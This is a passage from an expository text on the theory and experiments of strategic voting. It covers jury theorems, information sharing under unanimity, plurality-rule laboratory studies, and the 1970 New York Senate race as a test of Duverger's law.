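In very large groups, the problem with unanimity does not arise under other rules. Suppose conviction requires 80 per cent of the votes and each voter's signal is correct 70 per cent of the time. If everyone follows their signal, about 70 per cent vote to convict a guilty defendant, which is too few. If those with innocent signals instead vote to convict 60 per cent of the time, the vote to convict rises to 88 per cent for a guilty defendant and 72 per cent for an innocent one, so the group decides correctly in both cases. Strategic voters have a reason to adjust like this. If a single vote were much more likely to decide the outcome when the defendant is guilty than when the defendant is innocent, everyone would vote to convict, and in the opposite case everyone would vote to acquit. In an equilibrium where signals matter, the expected vote to convict must therefore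 be above the threshold for a guilty defendant and below it for an innocent one. Under unanimity, no vote share can be above the threshold, because it is 100 per cent.

Voters in an election also differ in what they want, so the usual standard is the informed majority decision, the option that most voters would favour if they knew the true state of the world. According to Han and colleagues, Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved in 1997 that a large election reaches this decision with high probability. In their model, the state can vary continuously, and voters' preferences are drawn from a distribution that covers the whole range between the two options. The model has only one equilibrium, so voters don't need to coordinate on a good one. The result does not extend to rules that require unanimity or near-unanimity.

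Voters must also know the distribution of preferences. Consider a reform that may or may not work. Independents, 40 per cent of the electorate, want it only if it works, and each has a signal about this that is 70 per cent accurate. Another 40 per cent always support the reform, and the remaining 20 per cent always oppose it. If independents follow their signals, the reform gets 68 per cent of the vote if it works and 52 per cent if it doesn't, so it passes either way. Independents who know how the others will vote can correct for this by opposing the reform whenever their signal is bad and half the time when it is good. It then gets 54 per cent if it works and 46 per cent if it doesn't, so it passes only if it works.

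Now suppose nobody knows whether the committed voters are 40 to 20 in favour of the reform or 40 to 20 against. Either way, a fully informed majority would want the reform if and only if it works. A bad reform with 40 committed supporters fails only if fewer than a quarter of the independents vote for it, and a good reform with 20 passes only if more than three quarters do. The independents' support would have to be more than 50 percentage points higher for a good reform than for a bad one, but with 70 per cent signals the difference can be at most 40 points. No way of voting therefore gives the right result in all four cases, however large the electorate is. When the distribution is known, any difference in support is enough, because independents can shift their votes until the threshold lies between the two levels of support.

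### When nobody knows who will gain

Elections can also fail to choose the option an informed majority would choose when voters know the distribution of preferences but not whom a policy will benefit. *Condorcet Jury Theorem in a Spatial Model of Elections* (Bhattacharya, 2021) places voters and two options on a left-right scale and makes the exact positions of the options uncertain. If voters know which option is further left, a large election elects the option an informed majority would choose. If the order itself is uncertain, there are three kinds of equilibrium in the limit, and only one of them has this property.

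Bhattacharya's main illustration is trade reform, which might help industry at the expense of farming or the reverse. Suppose that 55 per cent of voters work in industry, 35 per cent work in farming, and 10 per cent always prefer the status quo. If the reform helps industry, a majority should want it. But if everyone votes as if it will help farming, industrial workers vote against it, nearly all the farmers vote for it, and it fails with about 35 per cent of the vote.

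This can be an equilibrium even if the reform would help industry. A few farmers still respond to their signals, so the reform gets slightly more votes when it helps farming. It loses either way, but a tie, though unlikely in both cases, is much more likely with those extra votes. Voters who assume that their vote is pivotal therefore conclude that the reform helps farming, as everyone believed at the start.

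In the other bad equilibrium, being pivotal reveals little about who will gain. Moderates on both sides choose the status quo as the safer option, and only people at the two ends of the scale whose signals favour the reform vote for it. Bhattacharya compares this with votes on European integration in which the far left and the far right also joined forces, but against the treaty. Under some thresholds, an informed electorate would pass the reform whichever group gains, yet every equilibrium rejects it in at least one of the two cases.

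As evidence of a bias towards the status quo, Bhattacharya notes that only 8 of 44 proposed amendments to Australia's constitution and 1,080 of 2,610 statewide ballot initiatives in the United States had passed. These figures support the model only weakly, since many of the proposals may have failed because most people were correctly informed and did not want them.

### Voters who coordinate

In a Nash equilibrium, no voter can gain by changing strategy alone, but parties and campaign groups can change many votes together. Han and colleagues' 2023 paper gives an example with three voters: one always wants to accept a proposal, one always wants to reject it, and one wants to accept it only in the high state. In one equilibrium, the first two vote for what they want and the third follows her signal. If the two states are equally likely and each signal is correct 70 per cent of the time, the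 third voter gets the result she wants 70 per cent of the time. If all three followed their signals, she would get it 78 per cent of the time, and the other two would be no worse off on average, because the proposal would pass as often as before.

In a strong equilibrium, no group of voters can gain by changing their votes together. The 2023 paper proves that in a large electorate, every approximate strong equilibrium leads to the informed majority decision with probability close to one. The proof assumes that every voter likes the proposal more in the high state than in the low state. This assumption fails for the trade reform, where good news for one group is bad news for the other. A strong equilibrium may then not exist, because a large enough minority can overturn the result by acting together.

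Such coordination is hard in a mass election, so Han, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, limit the number of people who can change their votes together. With a limit of one, their solution concept is the ordinary Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Suppose, for example, that 60 per cent of voters want a policy only in the high state and 40 per cent want it only in the low state. The majority follow signals that are correct 70 per cent of the time, while half the minority always vote for the policy and half always vote against it. The majority's preferred option then gets 62 per cent of the vote in both states. A group with less than 12 per cent of the electorate cannot change that outcome. But if minority members who had been voting for the policy switch together, and they make up slightly more than 12 per cent of the electorate, the policy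 fails even in the high state, as they want.

Han and colleagues' paper on bounded deviations finds the exact threshold on group size for elections like this one. If no group above the threshold can coordinate, an approximate equilibrium exists in which the informed majority almost always gets its way. The threshold generally falls as the majority shrinks, partly in a straight line and partly along a curve, but stays above zero even when the majority is barely over half. More accurate signals raise it. The theorem guarantees only that a good equilibrium exists, so voters could still end up in a bad one.

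### Debate before the vote

Jurors who talk can pool their signals directly. Coughlan found that if their preferences are similar enough, they all report their signals truthfully and reach the same conclusion, so the voting rule no longer matters. No juror has a reason to lie, because the others will use her information exactly as she would.

When jurors may disagree about how much proof they need, whether they share information honestly depends on what they know about each other. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006) argue in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* that, when such disagreement is possible, members will share all their information only if they are uncertain about each other's preferences. This is surprising because private preferences led to worse decisions in the budget committee.

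An example with three jurors and majority rule illustrates the mechanism. Guilt and innocence are equally likely at the outset, and each juror receives an independent signal that is correct 70 per cent of the time. A harsh juror wants to convict if the probability of guilt is above 25 per cent, and a lenient one if it is above 50 per cent. The probability of guilt is 93 per cent with three guilty signals, 70 per cent with two, 30 per cent with one and 7 per cent with none. A harsh juror therefore needs at least one guilty signal among the three to favour conviction, and a lenient juror needs at least two.

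Suppose everyone knows that Ana is harsh and that Ben and Cleo are lenient. Ana has an innocent signal, and the others will believe whatever she reports. Her report changes the verdict only if exactly one of the others has a guilty signal. In that case, Ben and Cleo will acquit if she tells the truth, but if she claims a guilty signal, they will count two and convict, which Ana prefers at a 30 per cent probability of guilt. She therefore lies, and Ben and Cleo stop believing her because they can foresee this. If two jurors are harsh and one is lenient, the lenient juror has a similar reason to hide a guilty signal.

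Now suppose each juror is equally likely to be harsh or lenient, and only she knows which. Ana is harsh and again has an innocent signal. The lie still helps her if both colleagues are lenient and exactly one has a guilty signal (a probability of 10.5 per cent). But if both are harsh and both have innocent signals (about 9 per cent), the lie makes them outvote her and convict a defendant who is almost certainly innocent. This mistake harms her more than a successful lie helps her, because the probability of guilt is 18 percentage points below her standard in the second case and only 5 points above it in the first. She therefore does better to tell the truth.

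If a lenient juror hides a guilty signal, she gets an acquittal she wants 5 per cent of the time and one she doesn't want 10.5 per cent of the time. The stakes are equal, so she is honest too. In this example, uncertainty about how jurors lean supports full sharing only if the probability that a juror is harsh is between about 36 and 59 per cent. Outside that range, one type of juror is too confident about which way her colleagues lean to report honestly.

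Under unanimity, Ana risks nothing by lying. If all three signals are innocent, she can mislead the other two and then block the conviction with her own vote. If exactly one of the others has a guilty signal, the lie may persuade a lenient colleague to convict. So she wants to lie as long as there is any chance that a colleague is lenient. Three harsh jurors who would agree on every verdict can therefore fail to share their evidence only because they don't know that they agree.

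Austen-Smith and Feddersen show that this holds in a very general setting. Unanimity allows full sharing only if it is, in effect, common knowledge that all members have identical preferences in every case. Whenever full sharing is possible under unanimity, it is possible under every other rule, and majority rule can support it in some cases where unanimity cannot. The veto that unanimity gives each member makes what she says less credible, even though people often defend the rule for forcing a group to talk.

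In the laboratory, talk did not remove strategic voting entirely. The 1999 survey reports this from the jury experiments of McKelvey and Palfrey.

### Learning from the tally

A committee that cannot debate honestly, or has no time to, may still pool evidence through a series of votes. Gershkov and colleagues show how in a model where each member's ideal policy depends partly on her colleagues' signals. They cite an estimate that the chairman of the US Federal Reserve's twelve-member monetary policy committee gave his own signal a weight of 0.15 to 0.20. A weight of 1 would mean purely private values, and a weight of about 0.08 would mean that he counted every member's signal equally.

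Suppose three committee members choose among −1, 0 and +1, and each receives a signal of −1 or +1. Each member's ideal point is 0.4 times her own signal plus 0.6 times the average of the other two. If all three signals are −1, everyone wants −1. If two are −1 and one is +1, the ideal points are −0.4, −0.4 and −0.2. All three are closest to 0, so everyone wants that compromise.

Suppose the committee uses the successive procedure and votes first on whether to accept −1. Members with a signal of −1 should accept it if all three have that signal and reject it if only two do, but they cannot yet tell which is true. If every member with that signal votes to accept, −1 passes even when only two have it and everyone would have preferred the compromise. If fewer than two would vote to accept, −1 fails even when all three want it. With private values, voting on the extremes first made this procedure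 safe.

An amendment procedure that begins with −1 against +1 avoids the problem. Members vote by their signals, the chair announces the tally, and everyone can work out all three signals before the winner faces 0 in the final vote. No member gains by voting against her signal, whatever she believes about the others. If all three signals are −1 and Ana votes for +1, her colleagues infer from the two-to-one tally that the compromise is best, and she loses the policy she wanted.

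If the first vote includes the compromise, members again have to choose before they know enough. Announcing only the winner can also give members too little information. This happens in a committee of five or more with a compromise at 0 when members put a weight between 0.25 and 0.5 on their own signals. A preliminary vote on which extreme to consider first can fix the successive procedure because it reveals the signals. An open discussion beforehand can also fix it.

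Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues (2019) find in *The Art of Compromising* that the successive procedure without such a step elects the Condorcet winner more often if the extreme with more expected support comes last. If that extreme comes first, its supporters may settle for the compromise before they learn how few opponents they have. This result fits the common practice of leaving the government's proposal until the end.

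No procedure can guarantee the full-information winner when there are more than two possible signals, so Gershkov and colleagues propose a weaker standard, which is to choose the option that would beat every other option in separate pairwise votes among members who know only their own signals. Such an option always exists. If members vote myopically, ignoring earlier tallies and later votes, they elect it under an amendment procedure, whatever order the options are voted on. Strategic members may elect something else, because they learn more from each tally about which policy they want.

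## Twelve voters and three options in the laboratory

In a laboratory, unlike in a legislature, researchers can assign voters' preferences and change who learns them while keeping everything else the same. Tyszler and Schram (2015), in *Information and strategic voting*, did this with 288 students at the University of Amsterdam.

The students formed 24 electorates of twelve, and each electorate voted 40 times on options A, B and C. They used plurality rule, which is also common in mass elections. The option with the most votes won, even without a majority, and a random draw settled ties. Nobody could abstain. Before each vote, every student received one of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each with probability one third. A student earned 10 points if her first choice won and 1 point if her last choice won. If her second choice won, she earned 3 points in half the electorates and 8 in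 the others. Each point was worth five euro cents.

At each value, students in half the electorates knew only their own ranking and the odds. Students in the other half also learned how many of the twelve voters held each ranking. All 24 electorates faced the same 40 sets of rankings, so differences between them cannot come from different draws of rankings. The experimenters told students that only three of the six rankings could occur, which avoids Lehtinen's objection to models that don't explain how voters know this.

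### Equilibria with rankings hidden and shown

Suppose a voter ranks A-B-C, cannot see the others' rankings and expects everyone else to vote sincerely. The other eleven votes are most likely to split between A, B and C as 4-4-3, 4-3-4 or 3-4-4. In the first case, her vote decides between A and B. In the second, a vote for A makes A win and a vote for B produces a three-way tie. In the third, a vote for A produces a three-way tie and a vote for B makes B win, so this is the only case in which she might prefer to vote for B. If B is worth 8 points to her, she prefers it to the tie, which is worth 6.3 on average.

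Averaged over all possible splits, a vote for B lowers her payoff by 1.52 points if her second choice is worth 3, and by 0.43 points if it is worth 8. Sincere voting by everyone is therefore a Bayesian Nash equilibrium at both values.

When voters see the rankings, there are many equilibria. If five voters rank A-B-C, four rank B-C-A and three rank C-A-B, each row of the table is a Nash equilibrium at both values of the second choice.

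| Who votes for their second choice | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 4 | 3 | A |
| The three C-A-B voters | 8 | 4 | 0 | A |
| The five A-B-C voters | 0 | 9 | 3 | B |
| The four B-C-A voters | 5 | 0 | 7 | C |

Any of the three options can win, and excluding weakly dominated strategies doesn't rule out any of these outcomes, because none of them requires anyone to vote for their last choice. Complete information has made the prediction less definite, because voters who know all the rankings still have to guess which of these voting patterns the others expect.

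### When costlier mistakes are rarer

To choose among the equilibria, Tyszler and Schram use quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. Players in this model sometimes make mistakes, but they make costly ones less often than cheap ones, and they allow for the mistakes of others. In the version used here, a voter votes for option *j* with probability

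$$p_j=\frac{e^{U_j/\mu}}{e^{U_A/\mu}+e^{U_B/\mu}+e^{U_C/\mu}},$$

where *U*ⱼ is her expected payoff from voting for *j*, and μ sets the amount of error. The expected payoffs depend on how everyone else votes, so in equilibrium all the voters' probabilities must satisfy this equation at once. When μ is very large, people vote at random. As μ approaches zero, they almost always choose the best vote.

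With μ at 0.55, the equation gives about one strategic vote for every 16 sincere ones when the second choice is worth 3 and a strategic vote loses 1.52 points. When the second choice is worth 8 and the loss is 0.43 points, it gives nearly one for every two. These figures assume that the other voters are all sincere. In the full equilibrium, where the others make mistakes too, the predicted shares of strategic votes are 6 and 31 per cent, whereas the Bayesian Nash equilibrium has none.

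The method also selects a single Nash equilibrium by starting with random voting and following the equilibrium as μ gradually falls. This path leads to sincere voting when rankings are hidden. When they are shown, it leads to a different equilibrium for each set of rankings, and on average 22 to 24 per cent of the votes in these equilibria are strategic.

Tyszler and Schram also chose the model because it had fitted earlier experiments, including some on turnout. A good fit can be weak evidence, because Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, without further assumptions, the concept can fit any behaviour in any game of this kind. Tyszler and Schram avoided that problem by fixing the form of the equation and estimating μ from a separate pilot in São Paulo, so the model could have failed to fit the behaviour observed in Amsterdam.

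The predictions do not extend to mass elections. As the electorate grows, a single vote becomes less likely to change the result, so a mistake barely lowers a voter's expected payoff and the model's voters choose nearly at random. Tyszler and Schram (2011), in an earlier version of the paper with the same title, calculate that this happens with about a million voters unless μ is below 0.1, and say that they are not trying to explain strategic voting on that scale.

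### How the students voted

The table shows how the votes divided, with the model's prediction for strategic votes in the last column.

| Second choice worth | Others' rankings | First choice | Second choice | Last choice | Predicted second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | Hidden | 93.6% | 4.9% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 3 points | Shown | 80.6% | 16.9% | 2.5% | 16% |
| 8 points | Hidden | 79.8% | 19.2% | 1.0% | 31% |
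| 8 points | Shown | 74.0% | 24.5% | 1.5% | 31% |

When the second choice was worth 3, showing the rankings more than tripled the share of strategic votes, almost exactly as the model predicted. When it was worth 8, the share rose from 19 to 25 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09). The model predicted no change in this case, but it overestimated strategic voting whether or not the students saw the rankings.

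Among students who saw the rankings, supporters of the leading option almost never voted strategically, supporters of the second-placed option did so less than half the time, and supporters of the last-placed option did so more than half the time. Strategic voting also depended on where students themselves ranked the leading option. When the second choice was worth 8, students who ranked the leader second voted strategically 63 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for those who ranked it last. When the second choice was worth 3, the figures were 44 and 29 per cent, although the model had predicted the opposite order. The model predicted the number of strategic votes better than it predicted who would cast them.

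### Whether information improved the result

Tyszler and Schram call the option with the most first choices the "majoritarian candidate". If two options tie for the lead, the majoritarian candidate is the one that supporters of the third option prefer. In a 4-4-4 split, all three options qualify. They report that a majoritarian candidate won 72 to 88 per cent of elections with rankings hidden, and 93 to 96 per cent with rankings shown.

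The leading option did better when the rankings were shown, even though fewer people voted sincerely. Students who couldn't see the rankings did not know whether their own favourite was ahead, so some supporters of the leader voted for their second choice. In the electorate split 5-4-3, a single A-B-C voter who does this is enough to make B win by five votes to four, if everyone else votes sincerely. If each of the five A-B-C voters does so 5 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one will is 23 per cent. At 19 per cent each, it is 65 per cent. When the rankings were shown, the leader's supporters stayed with it, and the strategic votes came from people whose own favourite was behind.

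From these results, Tyszler and Schram conclude that revealing the distribution of preferences, for example through polls, is enough for voting to aggregate preferences correctly, where "correctly" means electing the option with the most first choices. A different option can have the highest total number of points, as in the 5-4-3 electorate.

| Winner | First choices | Total if second choice is worth 3 | Total if second choice is worth 8 |
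|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 63 | 78 |
| B | 4 | 58 | 83 |
| C | 3 | 47 | 67 |

When a second choice is worth 8 points, A yields 50 points for its five supporters, 24 for the three voters who rank it second and 4 for the four who rank it last, for a total of 78. B yields 40 for its four supporters, 40 for the five who rank it second and 3 for the three who rank it last, for a total of 83. The stray vote that defeats A is a failure of aggregation by Tyszler and Schram's standard, but it raises utilitarian welfare by 5 points. When a second choice is worth 3 points, the same vote lowers welfare by 5.

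As in this example, another option has a higher total than the majoritarian candidate in 20 of the experiment's 40 sets of rankings when the second choice is worth 8, and in 6 when it is worth 3. When the second choice is worth 3, always electing the majoritarian candidate would give an average of 71.2 points per election, compared with 71.9 from always electing the option with the highest total. When it is worth 8, the averages would be 84.2 and 90.5, and choosing an option at random would give 76. Information that helps the majoritarian candidate is therefore close to ideal for total welfare when second choices are worth little, but much less so when they are nearly as good as first choices.

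This does not mean that the informed students earned less. Whether they did depends on which options won when the majoritarian candidate lost, and the published results compare winners, not the points earned with and without information. Tyszler and Schram also said in 2011 that they were not claiming that correct aggregation in their sense maximises welfare.

The Condorcet standard seldom identifies a winner here. In the 5-4-3 electorate, A beats B by eight votes to four, B beats C by nine to three, and C beats A by seven to five. With these three rankings, a Condorcet winner exists only if at least seven of the twelve voters share a first choice, which happened in 11 of the 40 draws. In those draws the Condorcet winner is also the majoritarian candidate, but in the other 29, electing the option with the most first choices needs a different justification.

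That standard also doesn't match most people's idea of a fair collective choice. In *Interpreting the Will of the People*, Ambuehl and Bernheim asked people how groups should combine their members' rankings. Few followed a majoritarian rule, and most gave more weight to compromise options.

*The Problem of the Divided Majority* (Granic 2016) gives clearer evidence that information can raise welfare. Groups of seven voted repeatedly on four options. Two members ranked A first, three B and two C, while everyone ranked D second. D was the Condorcet winner and had the highest total, 560 points against 500 for C, 460 for B and 440 for A. Under plurality rule, groups mostly elected D when members knew one another's preferences. When members didn't know them, D almost never won and total welfare was lower. Under Tyszler and Schram's definition, though, the correct winner would have been B, which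 four of the seven ranked last.

The laboratory results also may not apply directly to opinion polls. The students in Tyszler and Schram's experiment saw everyone's true ranking, whereas a poll reports what people choose to answer. *Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (2018) notes this difference when comparing its own experiment with theirs. Tyszler and Schram accept that voters may have a reason to misreport their preferences if polls influence the result.

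### Voters who differ in intensity

In the first experiment, everyone in an electorate valued the second choice equally, so anyone who knew the rankings also knew the intensities. In *Strategic Voting in Heterogeneous Electorates* (Tyszler and Schram, 2013), a student's second choice was instead worth 3 or 8 points in each election, with equal probability and independently of everyone else's. Five electorates saw neither rankings nor intensities. Six saw how many students held each ranking, and the other six saw both these counts and how many students within each ranking valued their second choice at 3 and at 8. The 204 students faced the same 40 sets of rankings as in the first experiment.

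The selected equilibrium shows why the rankings matter so much more than the intensities, since voters who know only the rankings can tell that C is the option to abandon. With a 5-4-3 split and intensities hidden, nearly all the C-A-B voters support A, however much they value their second choice, and all the B-C-A voters support B. The election becomes a contest between A and B, which A usually wins because most of the A-B-C voters still support it.

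The students behaved much as this suggests, voting strategically more often when they saw the rankings, although the difference was only marginally significant for those with a valuable second choice (*p* = 0.058). Seeing the intensities as well made no significant difference to the overall rate of strategic voting or to how often the majoritarian candidate won. Voting did differ, however, among supporters of the last-placed option who valued their second choice at 8. With only six electorates in each group, the experiment could have missed small effects.

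Mixing the intensities did reduce strategic voting in one case where the model had not predicted it. Among students who saw the rankings and valued their second choice at 3, 12.6 per cent of votes were strategic, compared with 16.9 per cent when everyone shared that value. Tyszler and Schram suggest that people fall back on simple rules, such as voting for their favourite, when a situation gets more complicated.

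A utilitarian needs to know the intensities that the students barely used. In the 5-4-3 electorate, suppose the second choice is worth 8 to the A-B-C voters and 3 to everyone else. B then yields 83 points in total and A yields 63. If it is instead worth 3 to the A-B-C voters and 8 to everyone else, A yields 78 and B yields 58. Knowing how much the others would gain or lose was of little use to a student trying to maximise her own points, because it hardly helped her predict how they would vote.

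## A three-candidate election: New York, 1970

In 1970 New York elected James Buckley, a conservative, to the US Senate with 38.8 per cent of the vote. Two liberals ran against him. Richard Ottinger, the Democrat, got 36.8 per cent. Charles Goodell, a Republican who had taken a liberal position on the Vietnam War and also had the Liberal Party's nomination, got 24.3 per cent.

Myatt treats the 3,605,704 people who voted for Ottinger or Goodell as a single group who all ranked Buckley last. On that assumption, Buckley was a Condorcet loser, a candidate who would lose to each of the others in a pairwise vote. At least 63.5 per cent of the group had to vote for the same candidate to beat Buckley's 2,288,190 votes. Ottinger got 60.2 per cent, and would have won if about one in twelve of Goodell's voters had switched to him. The assumption probably overstates the majority against Buckley, since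 some Republicans who voted for Goodell may have preferred Buckley to a Democrat.

New York's liberals could not look up how many voters held each ranking of the candidates, as the students in Amsterdam could. Whether the liberals should have been able to unite behind Ottinger or Goodell depends on how much they knew about the overall split between the two.

### When everyone knows the distribution

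Maurice Duverger, a French political scientist, argued in the 1950s that plurality rule tends to produce two-party competition, partly because supporters of a third party come to see their votes as wasted. Political scientists call this tendency Duverger's law. Palfrey (1989), in *A Mathematical Proof of Duverger's Law*, turned the wasted-vote argument into a theorem. In his model, each voter knows her own ranking and how much she values her second choice. She doesn't know other voters' preferences, but she knows the distribution from which they are independently drawn, so in a large electorate she can predict the vote shares almost exactly.

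A simplified version, with Buckley's total fixed, shows what follows. Suppose a Goodell supporter gets a payoff of 1 if Goodell wins, *v* if Ottinger wins and 0 if Buckley wins. Her vote matters only if one of the liberals is level with Buckley. She should vote for Ottinger if

$$v\times\Pr(\text{Ottinger ties Buckley})>\Pr(\text{Goodell ties Buckley}).$$

Both probabilities are tiny, but only their ratio affects her choice. If there are *n* other liberals, each votes for Ottinger with probability *p*, and Buckley has *X* votes, the binomial formula gives

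$$\frac{\Pr(\text{Ottinger ties Buckley})}{\Pr(\text{Goodell ties Buckley})}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{2X-n}.$$

With 1,000 liberals, 635 votes for Buckley and *p* at 0.51, the ratio is about 49,000. With the actual New York totals and the same *p*, it has more than 16,000 digits. A Goodell supporter should then vote for Ottinger even if she likes him only slightly more than Buckley. Her switch and others like it raise *p*, which strengthens the case for switching, until every liberal votes for Ottinger and he wins.

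Conversely, if voters expect *p* to be below one half, the liberals all vote for Goodell, and he wins even if most of them prefer Ottinger. Palfrey finds a third equilibrium of this type, in which the contest is between Goodell and Ottinger. Conservatives expect Buckley to get no votes, so each votes for whichever of the other two she dislikes less, even though Buckley is the first choice of more voters than either of them.

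Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, make this circularity explicit in their definition of equilibrium. Voters act on their preferences and on their perceptions of which pairs of candidates might be in contention, and the result has to justify those perceptions. An equilibrium can produce a result that nobody likes. In an example from Myerson (1999), in *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems*, each side of politics has a corrupt party and an honest one. Everyone may keep voting for the two corrupt parties because a close race between them seems far more likely than one involving an honest party.

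In the other kind of equilibrium, Ottinger and Goodell receive equal shares of the vote. The two ties then remain about equally likely, and most liberals vote for their favourite. Palfrey concludes that this equilibrium requires the two challengers to be equally popular, but Myatt describes how it can occur when they are not, if some supporters of the more popular challenger switch to the less popular one.

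Suppose 53 per cent of the liberals prefer Ottinger, and liberals' values for their second choice are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the liberal vote to split evenly, the 5.7 per cent of Ottinger's supporters who like Goodell almost as much must vote for Goodell, which they will do only if a Goodell tie is about 6 per cent more likely than an Ottinger tie. With the New York totals, the formula implies that Goodell's expected lead over Ottinger must be about a tenth of one vote. If the expected lead were a hundred votes, nearly all the liberals would want to abandon Ottinger. Myerson calls such equilibria unstable because once voters think one of the tied candidates has fallen behind, her supporters start to leave and she falls further behind.

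Cox (1994), in *Strategic Voting Equilibria under the Single Nontransferable Vote*, extends the analysis to districts that elect *M* candidates but give each voter only one vote. In the most natural equilibria, exactly *M* + 1 candidates get votes. With one seat, that means two candidates, which is Duverger's law. Myerson reports supporting evidence from Japan, which used this system in districts with up to six seats.

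The New York result fits neither kind of equilibrium, because Goodell kept 1.4 million votes while trailing Ottinger by more than 700,000. Under complete information, the same result would be a Nash equilibrium, since Buckley won by 116,958 votes and no single vote could change the winner. The combination of private preferences and a known distribution rules it out, because voters can then imagine being pivotal and know almost exactly how their votes would matter.

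*Duverger's Law Without Strategic Voting* argues that candidates' strategic decisions are enough to explain two-party systems, so the prevalence of such systems does not show that voters reason in this way either.

### When voters must infer the split

Myatt drops the assumption that liberals know how many of them prefer each challenger. He measures a liberal's relative preference as the logarithm of the ratio of her payoff if Ottinger wins to her payoff if Goodell wins. Her payoff if Buckley wins is zero. Her relative preference is positive if she prefers Ottinger, and it is 0.69 if a win for him is worth twice as much to her as a win for Goodell. Each liberal's relative preference is the sum of a common part η, which nobody observes, and an individual part drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. If η is positive, a majority of liberals prefer Ottinger.

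Every liberal also has private evidence about η from her own preference and, for example, from conversations with friends. Her best estimate, *e*, is right on average but has variance κ². If she has learned the preferences of *m* randomly chosen liberals, including herself, κ² is the variance of individual preferences divided by *m*. Voters know how accurate such estimates generally are but not what anyone else has heard, so the liberals face aggregate uncertainty.

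In a large electorate, the true value of η almost completely determines the vote shares. Ottinger ties Buckley at one value, *h*, and Goodell ties him at −*h*. The liberal therefore has to compare how likely η is to be *h* with how likely it is to be −*h*. Since her beliefs follow a normal distribution around *e*, the comparison reduces to

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{Ottinger ties Buckley})}{\Pr(\text{Goodell ties Buckley})}=\frac{2h}{\kappa^2}\,e.$$

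She votes for Ottinger if this number plus her relative preference is positive. The formula does not include the size of the electorate, so the ratio no longer grows without bound as the electorate gets larger, as it did when the distribution was known.

The value of *h* depends on how the other liberals vote. If they all vote sincerely, Ottinger needs the true support of 63.5 per cent of them to tie Buckley. If they respond to their evidence, he needs less, because whichever challenger is ahead picks up extra votes, so the two critical values, *h* and −*h*, move closer together. A liberal who thinks Ottinger is slightly ahead then sees less difference between the probabilities of the two ties, and has less reason to desert Goodell. Myatt calls this negative feedback. It is the opposite of a bandwagon, in which each person who switches gives the next more reason to switch.

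We can calculate the size of the effect from Myatt's formulas. He assumes that the median supporter of each challenger values her favourite twice as much as the other challenger. Suppose each liberal's evidence is worth 25 opinions, and a Goodell supporter estimates that 52.8 per cent of liberals prefer Ottinger. If the others vote sincerely, she should consider an Ottinger tie 3.4 times as likely as a Goodell tie. On a scale where Goodell is worth 1 to her, she should vote for Ottinger if he is worth at least 0.30. In equilibrium, the critical levels of true support are closer together, at 53.7 and 46.3 per cent. An Ottinger tie is then 1.4 times as likely as a Goodell tie, and she switches only if Ottinger is worth at least 0.72.

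Myatt proves that there is a unique equilibrium among strategies that meet three conditions: all the liberals use the same strategy, each challenger gets votes from some types, and liking a challenger more, or having stronger evidence that he is ahead, never makes a voter less likely to support him. The strategy must also be a best response for almost every type once the electorate is large enough.

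The second condition excludes by assumption the equilibria in which all liberals vote for Ottinger, or all for Goodell, whatever they have heard. These are still Nash equilibria of the basic model, but Myatt defends excluding them on the grounds that they disappear under a small change to the payoffs. If liberals with very strong preferences consider the other challenger as bad as Buckley, they will always vote for their favourite. Both challengers then keep some votes, and the remaining liberals have to consider that either challenger could tie with Buckley.

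In the remaining equilibrium, some Goodell supporters vote for Ottinger, and some Ottinger supporters whose friends happen to favour Goodell vote for Goodell. On balance the more popular challenger gains. Myatt works backwards from the New York result, again assuming that a voter's evidence is as informative as 25 opinions, and estimates that 52.8 per cent of the liberals preferred Ottinger. Strategic voting raised his share of their votes to 60.2 per cent, but he still lost the election.

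### The chance of defeating Buckley

The table applies the different models to an electorate in which 52.8 per cent of liberals prefer Ottinger. Shares are percentages of all votes.

| What happens | Ottinger | Goodell | Buckley | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes sincerely | 32.3 | 28.9 | 38.8 | Buckley |
| Known distribution, liberals unite behind Ottinger | 61.2 | 0 | 38.8 | Ottinger |
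| Known distribution, liberals unite behind Goodell | 0 | 61.2 | 38.8 | Goodell |
| Known distribution, challengers tie | 30.6 | 30.6 | 38.8 | Buckley |
| Private evidence worth 25 opinions | 36.8 | 24.3 | 38.8 | Buckley |

With a known distribution, Buckley's defeat is either almost certain or almost impossible, depending on which equilibrium the voters expect. In Myatt's model, it depends on the true split and on how well informed the liberals are. If 55 per cent of them had preferred Ottinger, he would have received 68 per cent of their votes and won easily. Sincere voting would never defeat Buckley when the true split is between 60–40 in favour of Ottinger and 60–40 in favour of Goodell. In Myatt's equilibrium, the liberals defeat him in a quarter of that range if their evidence is as informative as five opinions, and in 63 per cent of it if their evidence is as informative as 25.

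Which candidate the liberals unite behind may matter less than whether they unite. Suppose each voter gets 1 if her favourite wins, liberal voters get 0.5 if the other liberal candidate wins, and every other result is worth 0. Utilitarian welfare, the sum of these payoffs, is then 46.7 per 100 voters if Ottinger wins, 45.0 if Goodell wins and 38.8 if Buckley wins. Uniting behind Goodell instead of Ottinger lowers welfare by 1.7, while failing to unite lowers it by 7.9. But if Buckley's supporters cared a quarter more about the result than the liberals did, welfare would be 48.5 if he won, so the liberals' failure to unite would raise it.

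As private evidence becomes almost perfect, the liberals in Myatt's model unite almost completely, and always behind the challenger most of them prefer. If the distribution of preferences were common knowledge, they could unite behind either challenger. Without common knowledge, an Ottinger supporter who has excellent private evidence that Ottinger is ahead has no shared expectation to follow, so she cannot be drawn into an agreed switch to Goodell.

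Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer (2017), in *Multicandidate elections*, tested the effect of aggregate uncertainty in the laboratory. Most participants voted sincerely when they were uncertain about the distribution of preferences. When they knew the distribution, they coordinated in large numbers behind one candidate, who almost always won. The participants' preferences were private in the sense that matters to Palfrey, so the result supports treating knowledge of the distribution as a separate assumption.

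### English constituencies in 1997

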